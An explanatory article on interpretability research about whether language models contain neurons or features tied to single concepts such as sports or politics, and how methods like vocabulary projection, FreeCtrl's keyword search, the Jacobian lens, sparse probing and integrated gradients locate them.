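# Concept-specific units in language models: whether they exist and how they are located

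## What is a concept-specific unit?

A concept-specific unit is a part of a language model that has been proposed as the carrier of one concept. It can be a neuron, a group of neurons or some other vector. A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and nobody labels any of those numbers "politics" or "sports" when building it. Researchers have nonetheless reported parts of such networks that respond to one subject or push the output towards it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses "concept" for any pattern that a model has learned to represent and a person can describe, from words starting with "anti-" to legal terminology. Politics and sports are broad concepts in this sense.

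Concept-specific units are of interest partly for practical reasons. If a model represented sports in a known location, an engineer could strengthen or weaken that concept without retraining the model. To judge whether a model does this, we need to know what such a location contains.

### From text to a running total

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means that the token is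 more likely to come next.

In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier token positions to the current one. A feed-forward layer, which contains the neurons, then processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters.

### Keys, coefficients and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading of these layers on which most later work on concept units rests. Leaving out constant terms, one can write a feed-forward layer as a sum:

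$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and each $i$ is one neuron. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, and the product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as the key. The function $f$ turns that product into the coefficient $m_i$. In the simplest version, ReLU, $f$ leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The coefficient then multiplies the neuron's value vector $v_i$, and the result is added to the stream. With ReLU, the neuron adds $3v_i$ if the product is 3 and nothing if it is −2.

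A neuron's value vector is the same for every sentence the model processes, and only its coefficient depends on the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means changing a model's output by adding vectors to its internal state.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys match patterns a person would recognise by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence openings that produced the highest coefficients, and a graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. Every key had at least one such pattern. For example, one key in the top layer fired on text about television shows, while one in the first layer fired on text ending in the word "substitutes". More generally,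 surface patterns dominated up to layer 9, and topics became more common from layer 10. Three out of 25 is a low threshold, though, and the keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, so the experiment is much better evidence that keys detect recognisable things than that each key detects only one.

The value vectors allow a more direct check. Since the residual stream is eventually multiplied by the output matrix, one can multiply a single value vector by that matrix to see which tokens it promotes. This vocabulary projection requires no input text, but it assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, an assumption that Geva and colleagues themselves called naive.

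A neuron's position is its layer and its number within that layer. For instance, *FreeCtrl* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) links the word "sports" to position (14, 1078) in GPT-2 medium. That model has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, or 98,304 in total. Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, has 442,368.

### Gated neurons have two poles

The formula above fits GPT-2. Most current open models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, use a gated version in which every neuron reads the stream with two vectors and multiplies the results:

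$$m = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, with a shallow dip below zero between them. Gemma uses a very similar function instead. Unlike the output of Swish, the second factor has no lower limit. Suppose the gate product is 4 and the other product is −3. The coefficient is then about −12, so the neuron subtracts about 12 times its value vector. If the gate product is −4 instead, the coefficient is only about 0.2.

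Two reading vectors can also make a neuron more selective. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) found that the two vectors are close to perpendicular in most neurons of the twelve models they examined. In several of the neurons they inspected, both vectors still represented the same concept. If the gate's reading vector is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1), a stream pointing along (1, 1) matches both, while one pointing along (1, −1) matches only the gate's. A neuron with (1, 0) as its only reading vector would fire on both streams.

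A gated neuron can do one job when its coefficient is positive and a different one when it is negative, because subtracting its value vector favours the tokens that adding the vector would suppress. Researchers have begun to call these two sides the neuron's poles, a term that Cammarata helped to spread in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Both poles matter in practice. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence in the top 3 per cent and the bottom 3 per cent of their range.

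A neuron can suppress the word its value vector matches more often than it promotes it. The value vector of neuron (31, 9634) in the model OLMo-7B-0424 closely matches the word "again". Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the model on about 20 million tokens. The gate was open and the coefficient negative 67.7 per cent of the time, so the neuron mostly suppressed "again", typically before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both products were negative 17 per cent of the time, and the neuron then promoted "again" where expected, such as after "once". The coefficients in these cases are positive but small because the gate is almost closed, so a researcher who collected only the strongest positive activations would have missed them.

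A position such as (14, 1078) is enough to identify a unit in GPT-2, whose neurons' activations can barely go negative, but in a gated model the sign of the activation is also needed. Older definitions don't fully account for this. Feldhus and Kopf, for example, count a neuron as having fired only when its activation is positive, which excludes the negative activations of every gated neuron.

### Units other than single neurons

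Neurons are already part of the network, so using them as units requires no extra training. Researchers consider other kinds of units mainly because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations. If this is right, the unit that represents "sports" may not be a neuron.

A concept-specific unit could be a set of neurons that together do what none of them does alone. It could be a direction, a vector in the residual stream that represents the concept whether or not any single neuron writes it. One common way to find a direction for sports, for example, is to average the residual stream over sports text and subtract its average over other text. Or the unit could be a learned feature, one of the vectors that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns so that it can rewrite the model's activations as a sum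 of a few of them.

Like a neuron, each of these has a reading side and a writing side. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present in the residual stream, or add the direction to it. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to recognise a feature and another to write it back.

### Firing on sports and writing about sports

"A sports unit" can therefore mean a unit that fires on text about sports or one that makes sports words more likely. People easily conflate the two meanings, but nothing in the formula requires a unit that does one to do the other, because the key and the value are separate vectors.

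A neuron can fire on text about one concept and promote words for another, as in a toy model whose residual stream has just two numbers. The first number is high in text about sports and raises the score of "coach"; the second is high in text about weather and raises the score of "rain". Neuron A has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1). On a match report, where the stream is (2, 0), its coefficient is 2, so it adds (0, 2) and makes "rain" more likely. Neuron B has the key (0, 1) and the value (1, 0), so it is inactive on the match report but fires on a weather forecast and promotes "coach". A search for neurons that fire on sports text would find A, while a search for neurons that promote sports words would find B.

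Neurons like A, though less extreme, would be useful in a real network. The network is trained to predict the next token, and the next token in a match report is often not a sports word. For example, the token after "the final ended 2–" is a digit, so a neuron that fires on match reports and promotes digits would help predict it.

Geva and colleagues compared each value vector's top-ranked token with the token that actually followed in the text that triggered the key most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and they matched for at most 3.5 per cent of neurons in higher layers. That is still far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, and the test is strict, since it counts "matches" as a failure where the text has "match". Even so, the results show that we cannot assume a neuron's output from the text that triggers it.

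Gerstner and Schütze's study of twelve models avoids the problem of exact matches by measuring the angle between what a neuron reads and what it writes. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25 per cent of neurons write to roughly a direction they also read, or roughly its opposite, and in layers 7 to 11 half of them do. The cutoff is generous (a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees), and many of the remaining 75 per cent differ from neuron A in that they still lean slightly towards what they read. Some of the others may well write something related, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". That would matter for a narrow concept but hardly at all for a broad one like sports.

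Automated descriptions of neurons usually start from the text that makes a neuron fire, so they can also miss what the neuron adds to the output. Neuron (28, 2760) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" through its negative pole in two unrelated settings: when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that the name doesn't appear in the neuron's automated description.

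Learned features show the same pattern. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features of two Gemma-2 models one score for reading and one for writing. The reading score is the share of a feature's strongest trigger tokens that also appear among the top 20 tokens of its vocabulary projection. For the writing score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far those top tokens rose. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 fires reliably on "primary" (reading score 0.82), yet amplifying it does almost nothing to make the model write "primary". When the feature is amplified very strongly, the model repeats "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 whose top tokens are all forms of "hair" scores zero on reading, but amplifying it by the right amount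 produces fluent sentences about a girl whose hair is a mess. Reading scores were high in the first half of the network and writing scores in the last third, which roughly indicates where to look for each kind of feature.

### Four tests for a proposed unit

A unit that seems to represent "sports" is easy to find. Four properties distinguish a unit that does represent the concept from one that only seems to, and a unit can have any of them without the others.

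The first is selectivity, or how well the unit's response separates text about the concept from other text. Selectivity is easy to overrate. For example, suppose a unit fires on 90 per cent of sports passages and 10 per cent of the rest, in a collection where one passage in twenty is about sports. Out of 1,000 passages, it fires on 45 of the 50 about sports and 95 of the other 950, so about two-thirds of the passages it fires on are not about sports. The 25 strongest examples could still all be about sports, because the unit may fire more weakly on other passages. The choice of comparison text also matters, since it is easier to separate football from cookery than from chess or an election campaign.

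A unit is necessary for a concept if the model loses the concept without it. The usual test is ablation, which means switching the unit off and checking what the model can no longer do. If the model loses nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because other units can compensate for the missing one. Geva and colleagues found hundreds of neurons active in each layer on a typical input, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent related things. A positive result needs a control, because an ablation that damages the model's writing in general will also damage its writing about a specific concept such as sports.

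A unit is sufficient for a concept if activating it produces the concept. The largest test of this kind on single neurons is probably the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue that pushed every neuron of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron (7, 271) pushed up, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." However, the pushes were very large. They started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer and were reduced only if the reply became incoherent. A vector that makes the model claim to be a virus at that strength may not do so at the strengths that ordinary text produces, so a claim of sufficiency means little unless it includes the size of the push.

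The last property is stability, which is whether the unit behaves the same way when the prompt, the text collection or the model itself changes. A description that fits a neuron on one dataset may fail on another, and Shone and Dunlap list this among the reasons many researchers gave up on neurons. Strong pushes also make replies depend on how prompts are batched. About a third of the replies in the *Neuron Persona Library* changed when the same prompts were rerun in different batches. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 survived three such reruns.

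## How are keywords linked to positions in the network?

To link a keyword such as "football" to a position, a researcher has to find which tokens each value vector promotes, usually by vocabulary projection, and then pick the vectors that promote "football" most. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) describes the projection method in full and reports a test of whether people could recognise concepts in its results.

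### From a value vector to a list of words

The output matrix $W$ has one row per token. Write $e_w$ for the row of token $w$ and $x$ for the residual stream after the last layer. The token's score is then $e_w \cdot x$, if we leave out a rescaling step that comes up again below. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. If a neuron adds $m$ times its value vector $v$ to the stream, the result is

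$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot (x + m v)) \;=\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$$

The first factor is what the model would have predicted without the neuron, and the second is the neuron's contribution. The part of the second factor that differs between tokens, $e_w \cdot v$, is the token's entry in the vocabulary projection. Sorting these entries puts the most strongly promoted tokens at the top, and the coefficient $m$ only scales the vector's effect.

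An example with a four-token vocabulary and a two-number stream illustrates this. The stream starts at (0, 1), which favours "senate", and the value vector is (1, 0).

| Token | Output row | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football | (2, 0) | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| coach | (1.5, 0.5) | 14% | 30% | 33% |
| senate | (0, 2) | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| the | (0.5, 0.5) | 14% | 11% | 5% |

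With a coefficient of 2, the stream becomes (2, 1), which raises the score of "football" from 0 to 4 and its probability from about 9 to 55 per cent. Multiplying the value vector by the output rows gives 2 for "football", 1.5 for "coach", 0.5 for "the" and 0 for "senate", so the projection correctly ranks "football" first and "coach" second.

The vector doesn't change the score of "senate", which is 2 in every column. "Senate" loses most of its probability only because the scores of all the other tokens rise. Geva and colleagues found that real models mostly work this way. When a layer displaced the top-ranked token, the ten strongest contributions in that layer gave the token an average score close to zero, while other tokens received larger increases.

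Before multiplying by the output matrix, GPT-2 normalises the stream, shifting and rescaling the numbers to a standard size. One could therefore project either the raw value vector or a normalised version of it. Geva and colleagues did both for every value vector in GPT-2 and compared the two lists of 30 top tokens. On average, 64.5 per cent of the tokens that appeared on either list appeared on both, which is 23 or 24 tokens. Raw projection is thus a fair approximation, though about a fifth of each list depends on whether the vector is normalised.

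### What human readers saw in the lists

To test whether a value vector's top 30 tokens form a meaningful list, Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of two models, the 16-layer Wikipedia model from their earlier work on keys and the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Graduate students read the lists for these 280 vectors and marked any pattern that at least four tokens shared. For one vector in the Wikipedia model, 24 of the 30 tokens were about position or direction, including "front", "rear", "aft" and "northbound". The list for one GPT-2 vector included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi".

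The readers could tie 55.1 per cent of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37 per cent in GPT-2. Because these are shares of tokens rather than vectors, the 37 per cent could come from many vectors with a partial pattern or from fewer vectors with a complete one. On average, the readers found 1.5 concepts per vector in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2.

People can find patterns in noise, so the study also included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The readers linked 22.7 per cent of the tokens listed for the random vectors to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 16 per cent in GPT-2. In the Wikipedia model these were all names, which fill much of its vocabulary of 267,744 words. The difference between real and random vectors in GPT-2 is much clearer if we count only patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9 per cent of tokens for real vectors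 and 4 per cent for random ones. The lists therefore contain information about the model, but the readers could link well under half of a typical GPT-2 list to a concept. The true share may be higher, since they saw the tokens without context and many GPT-2 tokens are fragments such as "iquette".

Individual value vectors were easier to read than the combined output of a whole feed-forward layer, which is one reason to look for concepts in single vectors. When the students read projections of whole outputs, the share with a pattern fell to 19.7 per cent in the Wikipedia model and 11.8 per cent in GPT-2, not counting patterns of punctuation and common function words.

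*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) offers a way to tell good keyword lists from bad ones without having a person read them. It measures how peaked a neuron's projection is using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens get extreme scores and nearly all the others get scores close to the average. The study compared neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a more peaked projection than 90 per cent of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, peaked projections became concentrated in the middle and final layers during training.

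The same paper gives a reason not to read too far down a neuron's list of top tokens. On Gemma-2, repeatedly taking the top tokens, hiding them, and taking the next ones did no better than chance at separating the different things a neuron promotes.

### FreeCtrl's search

The students needed 8.5 minutes per vector, so reading all 98,304 value vectors of GPT-2 medium at that speed would take about 14,000 hours. An engineer who only wants sports vectors can avoid this by starting from sports words, as Feng and colleagues do in FreeCtrl.

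They begin by collecting keywords for each attribute, their term for a topic or a sentiment. Topic words come from RelatedWords, a website that lists associated terms, and sentiment words from an existing lexicon. Such lists contain a good deal of noise, so each candidate word $z$ for attribute $a_i$ has to pass a filter:

$$G(z) = \frac{r(z, a_i)}{\text{average of } r(z, a_j) \text{ over the other attributes}}$$

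Here $r$ is the cosine similarity between the word and the attribute, which is close to 1 when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. FreeCtrl discards words for which $G(z)$ is below 1. For example, if "coach" has a similarity of 0.6 with sports and an average similarity of 0.2 with politics, business and technology, $G$ is 3 and FreeCtrl keeps the word. If "record" has a similarity of 0.3 with sports and an average of 0.35 with the others, $G$ is about 0.86 and FreeCtrl discards it. Between 200 and 300 keywords remain per attribute.

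This filter is lenient because a keyword's similarity to its own attribute only has to exceed its average similarity to the others. A word with similarities of 0.4 to sports, 0.5 to business and 0.2 to each of the other two attributes has a $G$ of 1.33, so it would count as a sports keyword despite being closer to business.

FreeCtrl tests the value vectors one at a time. It sets a vector's coefficient to 50, runs the model, and records the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Doing this for all 98,304 vectors gives a table of about 4.9 billion probabilities, with one row per vector and one column per token. To find the vectors for "champion", FreeCtrl keeps the $k$ vectors with the highest probabilities in the "champion" column. The top two are (21, 4020) and (12, 2719). The control centre for sports is the union of the vectors kept for each sports keyword.

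Feng and colleagues list one position for each of 65 keywords, five for each of 13 attributes. These are some of them, with layers numbered from 0 to 23:

| Attribute | Keywords and positions, from the lowest layer to the highest |
|---|---|
| Politics | republic (0, 2991), election (17, 1620), state (19, 84), politics (20, 1651), government (22, 3127) |
| Sports | sports (14, 1078), football (17, 573), coach (17, 1773), champion (21, 4020), game (23, 1928) |
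| Business | commerce (16, 2225), trade (17, 3938), business (21, 1631), finance (22, 2709), market (22, 876) |
| Technology | robotics (0, 3260), technology (0, 3260), engineering (0, 3780), science (13, 3160), internet (15, 547) |
| Religion | god (8, 1710), church (14, 3094), religion (18, 3564), bless (20, 691), faith (21, 3294) |

The five sports words lie in four different layers and the five politics words in five, from the first layer to the second-last, so neither topic has its own region. The only visible pattern is that 53 of the 65 positions are in the later, upper half of the network.

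Different keywords can also lead to the same vector. "Technology" and "robotics" share (0, 3260), and "Japan" and "Singapore" share (18, 1794). A vector that promotes both Japan and Singapore might be about Asian countries, which would suit FreeCtrl's purpose well, but calling it the "Japan" vector would be wrong.

A control centre is also much larger than the table suggests. FreeCtrl uses $k = 30$ when it controls one attribute and $k = 200$ when it controls several. With 200 to 300 keywords, the smaller setting selects 6,000 to 9,000 entries before the union removes duplicates, or up to 9 per cent of all value vectors in the model. The larger setting selects 40,000 to 60,000 entries. Removing duplicates must reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but a single control centre could in principle contain more than half of the network's value vectors. FreeCtrl's success in steering text to a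 topic therefore doesn't show what the single sports vector at (14, 1078) does on its own.

### Three claimed properties

Feng and colleagues argue that value vectors are suitable for control because they have three properties: convergence, diversity and prompt-invariance. Convergence means that the model's ranking of tokens stabilizes as the coefficient rises from 1 to 50. Diversity means that the vectors together can promote most of the vocabulary. Prompt-invariance means that convergence and diversity hold for any prompt.

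Convergence is measured by correlating the rankings at lower coefficients with the ranking at a coefficient of 50, which is treated as the ground truth. The average correlation over all vectors rises with the coefficient, but it has to reach 1 at 50 because there the ranking is compared with itself. A ranking that kept changing at a steady pace would also produce a rising curve. A better test would compare the rankings at 50 and 100, or compare each ranking with the vector's own projection.

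The evidence for diversity is that the top tokens of the 98,304 vectors cover up to 20 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, and their top 50 tokens cover more than 80 per cent. These numbers sound impressive until one asks what coverage to expect. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are almost two vectors for every token. If each vector picked its top token blindly, with all tokens equally likely, they would cover about

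$$1 - e^{-98{,}304/50{,}257} \approx 86\%$$

of the vocabulary. With 50 picks each, they would cover practically all of it. High coverage is therefore no sign that the vectors represent concepts. It does mean that most keywords will appear near the top of some vector's list, which is useful for an engineer.

To test prompt-invariance, the paper repeats the measurements with 35 prompts and reports that the results mirrored the earlier ones, but gives no figures. The claim is very likely true at large coefficients, but for a reason that has little to do with what the vectors represent.

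### Why a very large coefficient drowns the prompt

GPT-2 applies a normalisation, $N$, to the residual stream before every attention and feed-forward step and before the output matrix. Because $N$ rescales its input to a standard size, multiplying that input by a positive number $c$ makes almost no difference, so $N(cz) \approx N(z)$.

Now set the coefficient of one value vector $v$ to a large number $u$, and let $x$ be everything else in the stream at that point, including all the information about the prompt. The next step in the network reads

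$$N(x + u v) = N\!\left(v + \frac{x}{u}\right)$$

and the larger $u$ is, the less of $x$ remains. The later layers still add their own outputs to the stream. These outputs can't grow along with $u$, however, because the layers only ever read normalised input. If $d$ is the sum of everything they add, the final scores are

$$W N(x + d + u v) = W N\!\left(v + \frac{x + d}{u}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; W N(v)$$

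The expression on the right contains neither the prompt nor the later layers. It is the vocabulary projection of $v$, in its normalised version.

The toy model behaves the same way once we add a simple normalisation that divides the stream by its length. Suppose one prompt has the stream (0, 1) and another has (0, −1). With a coefficient of 0, the first prompt gives "senate" a probability of 63 per cent and the second gives it 6 per cent. With a coefficient of 2, the probabilities are 16 and 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 50, they are 7.1 and 6.7 per cent, close to the 6.9 per cent that the value vector gives on its own, so the choice of prompt makes almost no difference.

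Convergence and prompt-invariance follow from this arithmetic and would also hold for a vector of random numbers. The derivation doesn't prove that 50 is large enough for every vector in GPT-2. That depends on how long $50v$ is compared with the rest of the stream, so short vectors may not be close to the limit. To the extent that the vectors are near it, a single matrix multiplication would give the same results as FreeCtrl's 98,304 runs of the model, with much less computation.

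Projection still carries information, as the students' readings show, and a vector that ranks first for "football" out of 98,304 points towards that token more than the others do. But we can't infer from this how the vector behaves in normal operation. Geva and colleagues describe a coefficient of 3 as relatively high. On ordinary text, the ten strongest value vectors in a layer of GPT-2 medium typically account for only about 5 per cent of the combined size of all contributions, so no single vector comes close to dominating. Even FreeCtrl keeps its coefficients below 1.5 when it steers towards a topic, though it applies them to many vectors at once.

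The search also ignores the key vectors. It sets each coefficient to 50 without checking what text would raise it naturally. Position (17, 573) is therefore linked to "football" only by its effect when active, and the procedure does not rule out that the neuron fires mainly on unrelated text, such as recipes.

### Where the keyword search goes wrong

FreeCtrl looks up each keyword in one column of its table, and each column belongs to a single token, so a word that GPT-2 splits into several pieces has no column of its own. Using the first piece instead may be imprecise, because the first piece of a rare sports term may also begin many other words. Even a common word can have several columns, because GPT-2 treats "thank", "Thank" and "THANK" as different tokens, and also distinguishes a word with a space in front of it from the same word without one. Several versions of "thank" and "thanks"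 fill most of the top ten for the vector at (18, 2921), which suggests that variants of a word often score highly on the same vector, though they may not always.

Ambiguous keywords are a more serious problem. "State" is on the politics list, but it also appears in "state of mind". When Feng and colleagues set politics vectors to a coefficient of 5, GPT-2 wrote "a state of state mind is a state of state". "Game" could lead to football or video games, and the list for the attribute "American" includes "us" and "bush". The relevance filter can't separate a word's senses because it gives each word only one similarity score per attribute, and a value vector that promotes a token promotes it in all its senses.

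A top-$k$ rule also always returns $k$ vectors, however weakly they favour the keyword, because it only compares vectors with each other. If no vector in the model gave "quarterback" a probability above one in ten thousand, the search would still add the 30 highest-ranked vectors to the sports control centre, where they would count the same as a vector whose top token is "football". A minimum probability would help, as would requiring the keyword to be among the vector's own top 30 tokens. Showing that a match is more than a coincidence would still require tests against chance.

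In a gated model, a search at +50 would also cover only each neuron's positive pole, so it would miss the neuron that adds "John" through its negative pole unless one repeated the procedure at −50.

### The Jacobian lens

A value vector from layer 5 of GPT-2 medium passes through 18 more layers before the output, and any of them may transform or cancel it. Direct projection skips these layers and treats the vector as though the network added it right before the output. The later layers' effects hardly matter when the vector's coefficient is 50, but they do matter when it is 1.

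The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes them into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here, each entry is the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the stream at layer $\ell$, for very small changes. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so the J-lens uses an average over 1,000 prompts. It also averages over token positions, because a change at position $t$ can affect the output there and at every later position $t'$.

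$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over prompts and positions } t' \geq t$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation again, direct projection scores the tokens for a value vector with $Wv$, while the J-lens scores them with $W J_\ell v$. If $J_\ell$ leaves $v$ unchanged, the scores are identical, and they agree closely in the last few layers. In earlier layers, the two methods can favour different tokens. Suppose the later layers of the toy model, on average, moved the first number of the stream into second place. The value vector (1, 0) would then arrive at the output as (0, 1). Direct projection would still score "football" highest, but the J-lens would score "senate" highest.

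FreeCtrl's search pushes the vector so hard that it overwhelms everything else in the network. The J-lens is much better suited to questions about normal operation, because it measures the effect of a tiny push while the rest of the network runs as usual. It averages that effect across contexts, though, so a vector that leads to "goal" in match reports and to nothing in particular elsewhere may get a weak reading. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* examines why an average works as well as it does.

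## How else are such units located?

The keyword search finds value vectors that promote a word, without using the text that activates them. Researchers can also locate units by examining that text, how the model's answers change when they alter a neuron, or a written description of each neuron.

### Ranking neurons by response

To find neurons that respond to sports, one can run labelled sentences through the model and look for neurons whose highest activations all come from sports sentences. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, turned this idea into a score. They take a neuron's highest activation anywhere in a sentence as its response to that sentence, sort the sentences from the strongest response to the weakest, and compute the average precision:

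$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sports sentences, and $r_j$ is the place of the $j$-th sports sentence in the sorted list. Each fraction is the share of sports sentences among all sentences down to that place. Suppose six sentences are sorted in the order sports, sports, other, sports, other, other. The sports sentences are in places 1, 2 and 4, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 ≈ 0.92. It would be 1 if all the sports sentences came first.

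Six sentences are far too few in practice. A neuron that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of putting all three sports sentences on top. Suau and colleagues examined 414,720 units in GPT-2 large (its neurons and the outputs of some other layers), so about 20,700 of them would get a perfect score by luck. For each of its 1,641 concepts, the study used 100 to 1,000 sentences of each kind, which makes a perfect score by luck practically impossible.

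A unit with a high score may detect a keyword rather than the concept. For most concepts, every positive sentence contained a keyword such as "football", and none of the negative sentences did, so a neuron that detects only the word "football" would score perfectly. The study also included 297 harder cases in which both sets contained the same word in different senses, such as "lead" in a race and "lead" the metal. GPT-2 large had a unit that scored at least 0.997 for 202 of the 1,344 ordinary concepts, but only 10 of the 297 harder cases had a unit that reached even 0.985. Many of the high-scoring units may therefore be detecting words.

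The choice of negative sentences also affects how separate the concepts look. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) applied the same ranking to newer models, using 60 statements from a questionnaire on five personality traits. The top units for different traits overlapped much less than chance would predict. This is partly because a statement about one trait counted as a negative example for the other four, and no unit can rank the same statement both high and low.

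Average precision judges each neuron alone. Sparse probing instead measures how few neurons a simple classifier needs in order to recognise a concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, record a layer's activations on labelled text and keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes. They then search for the best set of $k$ neurons, train a classifier on those alone, and repeat this for values of $k$ from 256 down to 1. To score the classifier, they use

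$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of flagged examples that really contain the concept, and recall $R$ is the share of examples with the concept that the classifier flags. The unit in the first section that fired on 45 of 50 sports passages and 95 of 950 others has a recall of 0.9 but a precision of only 0.32, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.47.

Gurnee and colleagues searched for more than 100 properties of text in seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. They could detect some properties from a single neuron. Switching off one French neuron in the smallest model raised its prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and barely affected other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. Detecting the phrase "social security" took more than one neuron. Three neurons each fire on the phrase and on many unrelated things, but the unrelated things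 differ, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from other text.

A probe can only be as specific as its negative examples. If a researcher looks for a politician neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, the probe may return a neuron for people in general. Comparing politicians' names with other people's names removes that problem, but the probe may still return a neuron for everything political. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem when they looked for neurons that fire on the names of athletes in particular sports. The neurons they found fire on those sports in general, except the one for hockey players, which seems to respond to Canada instead.

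A concept that needs several neurons is also hard to interpret. Three neurons might jointly represent "living female soccer player" through superposition, or one might represent "living", one "female" and one "soccer". In either case, the classifier would be poor at $k = 1$ and good at $k = 3$. Because the method looks for the smallest sufficient set, it can also leave out a neuron that matters just as much as one already chosen but carries the same information.

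### Ranking neurons by effect

A neuron may perfectly separate sports sentences from other sentences and still have no effect on the model's next word. Ranking neurons by effect requires a prompt and a target answer. Let $P(m)$ be the probability of that answer when a neuron's coefficient is $m$, and let $\bar m$ be the neuron's normal coefficient on that prompt.

Ablation sets a neuron's coefficient to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls, $P(\bar m) - P(0)$. The result is easy to interpret, but the method takes one run of the model per neuron, or 98,304 runs for each prompt in GPT-2 medium. Gradient times activation needs much less computation, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. The gradient $P'(\bar m)$ is the change in the answer's probability per unit of change in the coefficient, and multiplying it by $\bar m$ gives an estimate of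 the fall that ablation would produce.

Gradient times activation underestimates the effect of ablation when the probability has levelled off. In the four-word toy model of the previous section, without normalisation, "football" has a probability of 9 per cent when the neuron's coefficient is 0 and 99 per cent when it is 10. Ablating the neuron at 10 therefore lowers the probability by 90 percentage points. Gradient times activation gives an estimate of only about 5 points, because the probability has almost stopped rising at 10.

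Integrated gradients avoid this problem by adding up the gradient along the whole way from zero to the normal coefficient. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used them to look for the neurons behind individual facts:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar m \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar m)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar m}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{20}\,\bar m\right)$$

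In the toy model, the 20-step sum gives 87 points, close to the true 90. The integral gives exactly 90, because integrating a derivative gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. So for one neuron changed on its own, integrated gradients are another way to compute the ablation effect.

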